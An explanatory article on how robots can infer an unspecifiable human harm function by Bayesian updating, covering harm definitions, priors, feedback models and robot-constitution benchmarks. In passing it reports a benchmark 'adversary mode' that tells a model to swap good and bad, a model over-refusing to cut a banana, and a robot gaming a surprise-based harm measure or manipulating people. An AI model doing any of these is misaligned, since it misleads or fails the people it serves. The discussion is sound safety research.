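# Bayesian inference over a human harm function that cannot be written down, and how a robot decides under value uncertainty

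## Why harm cannot be written down, and what a robot can do instead

Bayesian inference over a harm function is a method for keeping a robot from hurting people when nobody can give it a complete definition of harm. The designers supply a set of candidate harm-cost functions, or cost functions for short, with a probability for each. A cost function scores every course of action by how bad it is for people, so a lower number is better. The robot revises the probabilities as it observes what people do and say, and it accounts for its remaining uncertainty when it chooses actions. Much of the literature uses rewards or utilities instead of costs, which are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

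People have wanted a rule that stops robots from harming humans since at least Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), which introduced three laws of robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. An engineer implementing this law cannot rely on an ordinary understanding of the word "harm", as a reader of the story can.

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) treated Asimov's First Law as an engineering problem. They asked how to formalise harm, how an agent could avoid it with a manageable amount of computation, how to settle conflicts between avoiding harm and reaching a goal, and when an agent should stop a person from harming herself. In one of their everyday examples, a construction robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves the steam roller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway.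 In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape.

They proposed two written constraints. The stronger one, dont-disturb, takes a condition and forbids any action that would make it false where it was true at the start. With the condition "this file is on tape, or it still exists", the agent may delete only what it has backed up. The planning program checks each new action against the constraints before adding it to the plan, which takes little computation. In the disk example, the agent would archive the document first or look for another way to free space, and if it found none, it would refuse the order. The weaker constraint, restore, lets the agent make a condition false temporarily, as long as the condition is true again by the end, and direct orders override it.

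Weld and Etzioni could have used a utility function, but they chose constraints for computational reasons. An agent with constraints needs only some plan that satisfies them, whereas an agent with a utility function needs the best plan and may have to examine every plan to find it. As they observed, making an omelette means breaking eggs, and the question is how many. Answering it requires an exchange rate between harm and the goal, which constraints of this type don't contain. They considered adding a constraint to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but found that it might again force a search through all plans. They also assumed that the agent knows the state of the world completely, causes every change in it and can predict exactly what each action will do. They left open whether they had found the right way to represent harm.

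Princeton University's *An Asimov Box for Safeguarding Robots* (2026) describes Asimov's laws as widely referenced, with few if any efforts to implement them. There have been at least two, the 1994 attempt and *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). The 2025 paper provides methods for generating written "constitutions" for robots and a set of test cases, named ASIMOV, for testing them. It also provides automatic procedures for amending constitutions, whether written by machines or humans, which can bring them into closer agreement with the test cases. The amendments tend to make the rules more general. A general rule covers more cases, but it presumably also leaves more of the judgement about what counts as harm to whatever system interprets it.

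### Two definitions of harm

One might hope that a good enough definition of harm would close the gap. The definition that most writers start from is counterfactual: an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They choose a default action for comparison, such as giving a patient no treatment. They then use a causal model to work out how the person would have fared under the default, given what actually happened, and count the shortfall:

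harm = expected value of max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome))

Here U is the person's utility, a number that measures how well off she is. Taking the maximum with zero prevents her gains in some cases from cancelling her losses in others.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive, so an agent that looks only at survival is indifferent between them, but they say doctors systematically prefer the one that kills nobody. Under the formula, the milder treatment does zero harm, because no patient who dies under it would have lived without it. The riskier one has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered on their own. This harm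 is offset in the survival total because the riskier treatment also rescues more people who would otherwise have died, 40% against 30%. Richens and colleagues therefore let the designer subtract harm from the agent's utility a second time, multiplied by a chosen degree of harm aversion.

The counterfactual definition runs into trouble when a second cause would have produced the same outcome as the first. Suppose that Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so the definition implies that the heart attack did him no harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) avoids this verdict with a causal definition that has two main conditions. The person's utility must fall below a default level, and the event, compared with some alternative, must have caused this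 outcome in place of a better one. The test for causation allows the analyst to hold other facts at their actual values. One such fact is that the cannonball did not kill Batman. If the analyst holds that fixed and removes the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Richens and colleagues have a more elaborate version of their measure for such cases, so this example does not decide between the two approaches.

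In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) reanalysed the two treatments and found that the milder one harms 16% of patients and the riskier one 20%, compared with 0% and 10% in Richens and colleagues' analysis. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment, and take being cured as the default. A patient who dies under the milder treatment but would have survived under the riskier one therefore counts as harmed. They object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. That seems a fair objection to this default, though Richens and colleagues allow others, such as standard clinical practice.

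Both definitions take the utility function as given, and for a robot designer this matters more than how they differ. Another example from *Quantifying Harm* shows how much the result depends on the inputs. Medication keeps a patient stable at utility 0.5. Surgery either restores her to full health, with utility 1, or kills her, with utility 0 and a small probability p. If the default is full health, medication does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery is the less harmful choice. If she has lived with the medication for years and the default is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p, so medication is the less harmful choice. The definition supplies neither the default nor the judgement that life on medication is worth half of full health. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) likewise starts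 its restatement of counterfactual harm from a variable that already records whether the person is well off. With these definitions a robot can get from a measure of well-being to a measure of harm, which is useful, but nobody has managed to write down the measure of well-being.

### Four ways of being unspecifiable

"Nobody can write it down" may mean several things, and inference from human behaviour helps with some of them more than others.

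The list of relevant features may have no end. The pothole robot's instructions could also have covered oil slicks and steam rollers, and the robot would still eventually have met something they did not cover. This is why a rule that works where its author tested it can fail in a new setting. Inference helps only in part, because a robot can learn the weight of a feature only if it represents that feature.

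The knowledge may also be tacit. People recognise harm and steer around it all day, yet cannot state the rule they follow. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, writes that people are "terrible at specifying what we want", and cites King Midas and the Sorcerer's Apprentice as warnings. She proposes that a robot should be uncertain about its objective and treat human actions as observations of what people want. The Bayesian method is best suited to this case because people's behaviour shows what they cannot state.

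People also disagree about what counts as harm. Weld and Etzioni worried that an agent designed around one user's notion of harm would have to be redesigned for the next. Beckers and colleagues trace many such disputes to the default against which harm is measured. A waiter who gets no tip can plausibly claim to have been harmed in the United States, but not in a European country where nobody expects tips, though the causal facts are the same. On this analysis, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may be using different defaults. With more observations, the robot can learn what each person thinks, but those observations will not make people agree or determine whose view should count.

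Finally, there may be no fact about harm to specify. The philosopher Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions. One could accept his complaint about the concept of harm and still believe that there are facts about how well off people are. But if there are no such facts either, a probability distribution over candidate functions has no right answer to settle on. Bayesian methods make the contestable working assumption that there is a true cost function, which the people concerned would endorse and which the robot never observes directly.

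### Hot soup and a sleeping infant

For example, a care robot might have to carry a bowl of hot soup to someone in another room. The short route takes 1 minute but passes close to a sleeping infant. The long route takes 3 minutes and stays well away from the infant.

Each way is a course of action, meaning everything the robot does from start to finish, not just the state in which it leaves the house. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) describes an example that shows why this matters for harm. A robot nanny scores states separately, with 0.5 for a rescued child and −0.2 for a child in the water. If it adds up its scores, pushing a child into a lake and pulling him out again earns 0.3, while leaving him alone earns 0. Scoring the whole course of action can count the push against the robot.

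Features are measurable properties of a course of action on which its cost may depend. The soup example has two of them, the time taken and whether the robot passes close to the infant:

cost = minutes taken + h × (1 if the robot passes close, 0 if it does not)

The unknown is h, the harm of passing close, measured as the number of minutes of delay that would be equally bad. The robot considers three possible values for h. The probabilities it assigns to these values before it has any evidence about h are its prior.

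| Harm h of passing close | Prior probability | Cost of the short way | Cost of the long way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 11 | 3 |

The short way is better under the first two candidates, which the robot gives a combined probability of 0.9, but it is worse by 8 minutes under the last.

The example uses three values so that a reader can check the arithmetic by hand. In reality, no one could name three numbers and be sure that one of them is the harm of carrying scalding liquid past a baby, and minutes are an odd unit for measuring burns. The harm would also depend on how full the bowl is, how steadily the robot walks, and whether anyone else is in the room.

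The robot's doubt about h is value uncertainty, meaning that it does not know which cost function is right. This differs from uncertainty about what its actions will cause, such as how often it stumbles. The robot could measure its rate of stumbling in ten thousand trial runs with a bowl of water and learn nothing about how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid a given risk to the infant. It could also know exactly how people weigh that risk without knowing how large the risk is. In the soup example the physical risks are known, so all the uncertainty is about values.

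To learn about h, the robot uses Bayes' rule, a rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that candidate were true, then divides each product by the sum of the products. The results, which add up to 1, are the posterior. Suppose the infant's mother makes a remark that mentions no number but is five times as probable if h is 10 as it is if h is 0 or 1. The products for 0, 1 and 10 are then in the ratio 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.5, and dividing by their sum, 1.4, gives posterior probabilities of about 0.43, 0.21 and 0.36. The probability of the most harmful candidate has risen from 0.1 to about 0.36.

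The "five times" has to come from somewhere. It comes from an observation model, an assumption about how probable each human response is under each candidate cost function. The commonest is noisily rational choice, also known as Boltzmann-rational choice, on which people usually pick the better option and slip more often when the options are close:

probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(−β × its cost)

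The number β, which is never negative, sets how reliably a person chooses the option with the lower cost. If she carries the soup herself and her h is 1, the short way has a cost of 2 and the long way has a cost of 3. She takes the short way half the time when β is 0, 73% of the time when β is 1, and about 95% of the time when β is 3. Dragan uses a formula of this type, with rewards in place of costs and no separate β, and puts the result into Bayes' rule.

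These probabilities depend only on how much worse one option is than the other. If h is 10, the short way is worse by 8 minutes, and with β at 1 the same person would take it about 3 times in 10,000. Walking close past the infant with hot soup is therefore ordinary if h is low but very rare if h is 10, so a robot that sees someone do it has evidence that h is low.

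## The candidate harm functions and the prior over them

A robot can have beliefs about a harm function that nobody can write down, much as a doctor can judge how likely different weights are for a patient before weighing him. The robot needs a set of candidate harm functions, called the hypothesis space, and a prior that assigns probabilities to them.

Decision theorists traditionally assigned probabilities to events but treated a person's utilities as fixed numbers that an interviewer had to collect. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, a conference paper from 2000 that went online in 2013, Chajewska and Koller (2013) argued that one can treat a utility as a random variable, like any other unknown quantity. Their main example was prenatal testing, where an outcome combines the type of test, the health of the fetus, the possible loss of the pregnancy, what the parents know, and whether a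 later pregnancy succeeds. This gives 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers covered about 10 outcomes an hour, so a full interview would take more than six hours, and people's answers become less consistent as they tire.

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) concluded that it is "virtually impossible" to obtain anyone's exact utility function, so they used a probability distribution over possible utility functions instead. Clinicians had often used a single utility function for all patients, which led them to recommend prenatal testing to every woman over 35, regardless of how she felt about the risk of miscarriage.

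### Lists and weighted sums

The simplest hypothesis space is a finite list, for which the robot can compute the posterior exactly. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, used a list for a wheeled robot in a simulated village with grass, asphalt and mud. Each terrain could have a reward of −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate reward functions. Ten terrains would give more than a million. A list is also coarse, so it can represent water as ten times worse than grass only if the designer includes values that far apart. The soup robot's list has no candidate under which passing close is as bad as 4 minutes of delay.

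The 64 candidates have the form that most of this literature uses, a weighted sum of features:

C = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ is the list of feature values for a course of action and w is the list of weights. In the soup example the weights are 1 and h. The weights can also take any value in a range, in which case the prior is a curve over that range. *Learning Structured Preferences* describes both this approach and a simpler one, in which a person ranks her goals from best to worst. With weights, a robot can score any course of action whose features it can measure, including new options that a ranking doesn't cover.

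Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of options unchanged, so the scale of each candidate is arbitrary. The soup example fixes the scale by giving a minute of delay a weight of 1.

A plain weighted sum can't express harm that depends on a combination of features. Suppose that passing close to someone with hot soup does 10 units of harm, while passing close with cold soup, or staying away with either, does none. Moving closer then adds 10 units if the soup is hot and none if it is cold, so no single weight on closeness is right. The designer has to add a feature for "hot and close". Chajewska and Koller generalised this remedy. They put variables that interact into small groups, which may overlap, gave each group its own utility function, and added the functions up. People find such structures hard to describe, so they used an algorithm to search for the grouping that best fitted a database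 of many people's utilities. However, the number of parameters grows exponentially with the size of a group.

### Different kinds of people, and neural networks

A single set of weights also assumes that everyone in the data has the same values. If h is 0 for half of the families and 10 for the other half, a robot that fits one h to all of them may end up with a value in between that fits none of them. Chajewska and Koller therefore modelled the population as several groups, each with its own typical utilities and spread around them.

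In a nonparametric model, the designer doesn't have to fix the number of groups in advance. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses a Dirichlet process, a prior under which a new person joins an existing group with probability proportional to its size, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant α. If α is 1 and there are groups of six and three people, the next person has a 60% chance of joining the larger group, a 30% chance of joining the smaller one and a 10% chance of starting a third. The program then weights these chances by how well each group's values explain what the person did.

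They tested this on a simulated grid of coloured objects, with 20 demonstrations from two types of demonstrator, one drawn to red and the other to blue. The program sorted all 20 correctly. When they added a third type, its accuracy fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They report that it still found the right number of types in every run, which conflicts with their report that it kept merging two types on one grid. Another grid contained no blue objects, so the demonstrators drawn to blue could show only that they avoided red. People whose values differ only over things they never encounter will behave alike, so no prior over groups can separate them.

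The number of value types in this model can grow with the data, but each type is still a weighted sum over the same 16 features, so the model can't represent concerns outside them.

A neural network is less restricted, because it can compute its own features from camera images or other raw data and combine them in ways that nobody listed. But it usually needs more data. Ellis and colleagues chose a weighted sum over a deep network because they wanted the robot to learn from few demonstrations. It is also harder to give a network a sensible prior, because a designer may have an opinion about the weight on mud but is unlikely to have one about any of the millions of numbers inside a network. The prior then depends on the network's structure and training, and designers can examine it only through the network's outputs. A network also can't learn from what its sensors miss, such as the temperature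 of soup if it has only an ordinary camera.

### Features left out and features never met

Under Bayes' rule, a candidate that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however strong the evidence. Leaving a feature out of the weighted sum therefore means being certain that its weight is zero. If the soup robot has no feature for noise, it will never conclude that noise is the problem, even if the parents wince every time it clatters past the cot. It has to attribute their reaction to something else, which may lead it to a wrong belief about h.

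If a feature is in the space but absent from the data, the robot remains uncertain about it. Ellis and colleagues showed this with mud. A person drove the robot through a part of the village that had no mud, keeping almost entirely to asphalt. Afterwards the robot was nearly certain about the weight on asphalt, but its probabilities for the weight on mud were still spread almost evenly, at 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that all values are equally likely.

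Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring a reward function from behaviour, produces a single set of weights. Trained on the same demonstrations for comparison, it gave grass a weight of −0.30, because the driver had avoided it, and left mud at its starting value of 0. A robot using these weights therefore preferred mud to grass, although it had no evidence about mud. In three test scenarios, it spent 31%, 17% and 90% of its route in mud. The Bayesian robot, starting from a nearly uniform prior, spent 21%, 0% and 0%, though its route in the second scenario was about 63% longer.

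This result comes partly from the prior. The four permitted values average −0.5, so unfamiliar terrain counted as mildly bad before the robot had seen anything, and the weight it finally used for mud was −0.69. If the permitted values had run from −1 to 2, the average would have been positive. The robot avoids treating ignorance as a weight of exactly zero by keeping its uncertainty, but the prior determines whether it treats unknown things as bad or good.

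### Where the prior comes from

The prior can decide what the robot does when there is little evidence. Suppose the soup robot minimises average cost, which is one of several possible rules. The long way takes 2 minutes more, so the robot takes the short way, past the infant, if the average value of h is below 2. Under the prior in the example, the average is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.3, so the robot takes the short way. If the designer had given h = 0 a probability of 0.5 and h = 10 a probability of 0.2, the average would have been 2.3 and the robot would have taken the long way.

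Designers can use their own judgement to set the prior. Ellis and colleagues trained a second Bayesian model with a prior preference among the terrains, and in the first scenario the time in mud fell from 21% to 6%. But they knew mud was the hazard in the test, so it is hard to tell how much a prior chosen without that knowledge would have helped.

Data on other people can replace some of this guesswork. Chajewska and Koller learned their prior from 51 women at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco, each of whom had assessed 22 outcomes. The best models contained three groups of women with differently structured utilities, but Chajewska and Koller warned that the sample was too small to show the true structure. In simulated data, combining a person's answers with the learned prior gave estimates closer to her true utilities than using her answers alone. An interviewer can also use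 the prior to identify unusual answers and check them for mistakes. However, the prior disadvantages anyone who sincerely holds rare values, because it shifts the estimate of her utilities towards the majority's.

Population data are lacking when a situation is new or very personal. A music service can predict which songs a listener will like from what similar listeners play, but nobody has data on how people react to a catastrophe that has never happened. More generally, people care about far more outcomes than their behaviour reveals, which *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls the value generalisation problem. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one.

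His answer is that values support one another, so a robot can infer some of them from others. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values health. The value V of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the other outcomes x

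Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

P is the person's own probability, so the impact is her expected value from x if o happens minus her expected value if it doesn't. The soup example uses losses instead of values. Suppose the parents would accept 10,000 minutes of delay to prevent a scald, and believe that passing close raises the chance of one from 0 to 1 in 1,000. If the risk of a scald is their only objection to passing close, h is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If they would accept only 1,000 minutes, h is 1. A robot that has seen how this family treats kettles and stoves can therefore estimate h before anyone has carried soup past the infant.

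An ordinary utility function doesn't represent why a person values something, as de Font-Reaulx points out. It represents that Miriam values both getting a flu vaccination and not having flu, but not that she values the vaccination as a way to avoid flu. A robot that sees her get vaccinated may conclude that she enjoys it.

De Font-Reaulx supports the proposal with an argument and a formula but tests no system. The proposal seems strongest for harms such as scorpion stings and scalds, where nearly everyone shares the basic values and the causal links are plain. The robot still has to learn those values and what the person believes. If the parents wrongly think that passing close is perfectly safe, the formula gives an h of 0. De Font-Reaulx raises this problem with the case of a person who smokes only because he thinks it harmless, and leaves open whether a machine should serve the values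 people have or those they would have if they were better informed.

### Language models and robot constitutions

Language models are another source for the prior. They are trained on a great deal of text in which people describe injuries, accidents and things one shouldn't do, so a designer can ask one whether it is wise to leave an oil slick on a highway. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, measured how closely such judgements agree with people's. The constitutions they generated are lists of plain-English rules that a designer puts in the prompt of the model that controls or supervises the robot.

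The Google DeepMind team started with frames from videos of everyday tasks in homes and offices. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that handles both images and text, proposed a way to make each scene hazardous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edited the frame to match. Gemini then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. Context matters because cutting a table leg with a chainsaw may be acceptable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table. Other test questions came from injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the bad instruction is to forget the guard.

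A program built constitutions by adding a rule only if the existing rules didn't cover it and it didn't conflict ethically with them. To amend a rule, a language model generated a case in which the rule went wrong and rewrote the rule to handle it. Asimov's First Law, for example, might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended law allows for minimising harm.

Sermanet and colleagues scored a constitution by asking Gemini whether each instruction violated it and counting how often the answer agreed with people's judgement that the instruction was undesirable. They did this in a normal mode and in an adversary mode, where they instructed the model to swap good and bad but still obey the constitution.

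| Rules given to the model | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline result is the best average, 84.3%. In normal mode, the same constitution improved on having no rules by only about 4 points, and the comparison favors it because the model without rules had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable. The rules helped most when something had corrupted the model's judgement. The best constitution is about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, while the 32-rule version is about 12,500.

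These results suggest that a language model can supply a reasonable first guess about which actions people consider harmful, but they don't supply a prior over cost functions. The human labels are yes or no, so they don't show how many minutes of delay a hazard is worth, and voting on the labels hides disagreement. In a live demonstration, the system put the chance of a violation at 0% for using a knife on a banana and 92% for using it on a hand. A designer would need further assumptions to turn these probabilities of breaking a rule into probabilities for h. The system also made mistakes that a person wouldn't, such as refusing in another trial to allow the banana to be cut on the grounds that it was fragile.

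The successor benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, appeared in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). It adds video to text and images, tests whether models respect physical constraints on a robot's actions, and draws on injury records that hospitals continually update. But a question about a fixed scene doesn't capture how each action of a moving robot may change the risks it faces next. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) makes this point about static text benchmarks, which it considers useful but limited, and adds that safety scores from simulation may not carry over to real robots.

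### Harm as surprise

The representations described so far leave it to the data and the prior to determine what harm is. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, propose a fixed formula:

harm = −log P(d)

Here d is what the person senses and does, together with her internal states, and P(d) is its probability under her own model of the world. The harm is 0.7 when P(d) is one half, 6.9 when it is one in a thousand, and 13.8 when it is one in a million. The formula comes from active inference, a theory on which organisms act to make their experience probable under their own models. On this theory, a person's model describes both how she expects things to go and how they should go for her.

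Da Costa and colleagues use the formula to sketch Asimov's First Law. The robot infers the person's model from her behaviour, estimates her current level of harm, and acts to move it towards a target distribution in which low harm is more probable than high harm. It also acts to reduce its uncertainty about her, for instance by asking questions. Da Costa and colleagues say the definition is fairly established within active inference. They also say equations derived from it reproduce some known behaviour of animal groups under harm, which they call support after the fact. They offer the laws as an illustration and say a working version would require agents that nobody has yet built.

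Whether surprise is a credible measure of harm depends on what P means. If P is an ordinary forecast, an unexpected inheritance would count as a serious harm, while pain would count as little harm to a patient who has learned to expect it every morning. A robot could lower a person's harm score by making her life monotonous or by teaching her to expect bad treatment. The score also rises with the detail of the description. A day described by ten independent facts, each with probability one half, scores 6.9, and the same day described by twenty such facts scores 13.9. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the level of detail in the robot's model of the person needs careful choice, and that a robot maximising her well-being might still deceive or manipulate her.

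If P expresses preferences instead, as it is meant to in active inference, the inheritance is no longer a problem, because it has a high probability under P. But the formula then constrains very little what harm can be. For any cost function C over a finite set of outcomes, making P proportional to exp(−C) makes −log P equal to C plus a constant. The formula would fit whether the infant's parents had an h of 0 or an h of 10. The robot would still need a set of candidates for P, with a prior over them, before it could learn anything from what the parents do.

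## How human feedback updates the belief

A robot can learn about harm by treating people's actions as choices. It lists what a person could have done, calculates how probable her actual choice was under each candidate harm function, and applies Bayes' rule.

Suppose the soup robot once sees the infant's mother carry a bowl of hot soup the long way instead of the short way, her only other option. If her choice is noisily rational with β = 1, she takes the long way with probability exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−c)), where c is the cost of the short way. If h is 0, then c is 1 and she takes the long way only about 12% of the time.

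| Harm h of passing close | Prior | Probability of the long way | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.119 | 0.0715 | 0.284 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.269 | 0.0807 | 0.320 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.1000 | 0.396 |

The products add up to 0.2522, and dividing each by this sum gives the posterior. The average of h rises from 1.3 to 4.28, so the expected cost of the short way rises from 2.3 to 5.28, while the cost of the long way stays at 3. A robot that minimises expected cost therefore switches to the long way after seeing a single detour. It switches even though the two candidates under which the short way is better still have a combined probability of 0.6, because the short way is so much worse under the third.

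If the mother had taken the short way, the probability that h is 10 would have fallen from 0.1 to about 0.00005. This update would be much larger because a person with an h of 10 would hardly ever take that way. One hurried walk would remove nearly all of the robot's caution, which is reasonable only if β is about right.

The result also depends on the list of options. If a laundry basket had blocked the short way, the mother could only have taken the long way. That choice would have had probability 1 under every candidate, so the posterior would have equalled the prior. A robot that failed to notice the basket would still have made the update in the table.

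### Pushes, stop buttons and untrodden carpets

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended this calculation to behaviour that doesn't look like a choice between routes. A cost function scores what the robot does, so it can't directly score a shove or a sentence. They therefore added a grounding function, which translates each thing the person could do into the robot behaviour it stands for. The robot can then calculate the probability of each option:

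P(option c) = exp(−β × cost of what c stands for) / (sum of the same expression over all the options)

If an option stands for several possible behaviours, the robot uses their average harm. Jeon and colleagues call any feedback that fits this formula a reward-rational choice.

| Feedback | What the person could have done | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Any course of action open to her | That course of action |
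| Physical correction | Any push on the robot | The planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Stop command | Stop the robot, or do nothing | Staying where it is, or carrying on as planned |
| Approval | Approve, or disapprove | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |
| State in which the robot finds a home | Leave the home in any possible state | The past behaviour that could have led to that state |

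The formula also covers pairwise comparisons and the reward functions that designers write.

For example, suppose the soup robot sets out on the short way and the mother can press a stop button before it reaches the cot. If she does, someone has to fetch the soup, for a total cost of 5. With β at 1, the probability that she presses the button is 0.018 if h is 0, 0.047 if h is 1 and 0.998 if h is 10. Starting from the original prior, a stop raises the probability that h is 10 from 0.1 to 0.80, whereas the detour raised it to only 0.40. The stop is stronger evidence because she accepts a higher cost to keep the soup away from the infant.

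The robot can also learn from her not pressing the button. If she is watching and does nothing, the probability that h is 10 falls to about 0.0003. But if she is asleep, her inaction isn't a choice and should leave the belief unchanged. So when nobody stops the robot, it has to know whether anyone could have done so before it updates its belief.

Most earlier methods for physical corrections changed the robot's movement but not its objective, so a father who pushed the robot away from the cot today might have to push it again tomorrow. Under the formula, his push is evidence about cost. The robot works out the path each possible push would have produced, keeping the start and end points fixed, and compares the costs of those paths. The size of the push is also evidence, because he could have pushed harder.

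Approval is harder to interpret. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward or punish a robot for how well it does relative to their expectations. In their model, approval means that the person prefers what the robot did to what she expected. If the parents expected the robot to pass the cot and it did, their "well done" has a probability of one half under every candidate, so the robot learns nothing about h from it. If they expected a detour, the same words are evidence that h is low, but the robot usually has to guess what they expected.

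The state of a home is evidence because it results from what people did there earlier. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can reach its goal along a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have presumably avoided walking on it, so the robot should too, even though it never saw them avoid it. Rohin Shah and colleagues, who introduced this idea, added up the probabilities of all the past behaviour that could have led to the present state. Jeon and colleagues treat the state itself as people's choice, which gives a slightly different formula.

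The robot can also update its belief from what a person says. Standing still would obey the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said that instead. By considering what else she could have said, the robot can infer that she wants it to go somewhere.

These examples all use the exponential formula. Jeon and colleagues derive it by assuming that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best, and then selecting the distribution that requires the fewest further assumptions. The result is noisily rational choice, with a smaller β for a wider margin. If β is infinite, the person never makes a mistake and each choice rules candidates out completely. The mother's single detour would then leave only h = 10, because the short way is better under the other two candidates.

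The robot combines several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, using a different β for each type if necessary. A second detour by the mother would raise the probability that h = 10 to 0.77. But this assumes that her choices are independent once h is known. If she took the long way the second time out of habit, the robot would be counting the same evidence twice.

Jeon and colleagues also suggest that the robot learn from the type of feedback a person chooses. If the mother could have nudged the robot but stopped it instead, she presumably thought a nudge would not be enough. In their simulations, when the robot could select the type of feedback to request, demonstrations were the most informative at the start, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

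The formula is a recipe for building observation models and doesn't establish that people behave this way. Its flexibility is also a weakness, because the designer has to choose the options and the translation, and if either is wrong, the robot may draw a confident but wrong conclusion. Dragan adds that people act differently when they know a robot is learning from them, because they start to teach. For example, a mother might take a wider detour for the robot's benefit than she would take alone.

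### What decisions under uncertainty reveal

People often have to act without knowing the facts, and *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) showed that this can make their values easier to infer. The paper studied inverse decision theory, which infers how a person weighs one kind of mistake against another from a series of yes-or-no decisions.

Their main example is an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so one can scale them to add up to 1. If the probability of a heart attack is q, then:

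expected cost of treating = (1 − q) × c

expected cost of not treating = q × (1 − c)

Treating is at least as good as not treating when q is c or more, so the doctor starts to treat when q reaches c. If she treats patients at 20% but not at 10%, c is between 0.1 and 0.2. She therefore considers a missed heart attack between 4 and 9 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

If the correct decision is always obvious, we learn nothing about c from her choices, because every competent doctor treats a definite heart attack and sends a healthy person home. Laidlaw and Russell make the same point about quarantine. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, but people may disagree about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result, depending on how they weigh public health against freedom of movement.

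In the soup example, the robot can similarly estimate the mother's h from what she does when she isn't sure whether the infant is in his cot. The detour takes 2 extra minutes, and passing close does harm only if he is there. If she makes no mistakes, she takes the detour when the probability that he is there, multiplied by h, is greater than 2. If she knows he is there, a detour shows only that h is more than 2, and if she knows he isn't, she takes the short way whatever her h is. But if she takes the detour when the probability is 30% and not when it is 10%, h must be between about 6.7 and 20.

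Laidlaw and Russell calculated how many decisions are enough to estimate c to within a margin ε, with a probability of error of at most δ:

number of decisions = log(2/δ) / (p × ε)

Here p is the probability density of q near the threshold, which measures how common borderline cases are. If p is 1, an observer needs about 74 decisions to estimate the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline cases are ten times rarer, the observer needs about 740. If there are none, p is zero and no number of decisions is enough. Provably, no other method can do better by more than a constant factor.

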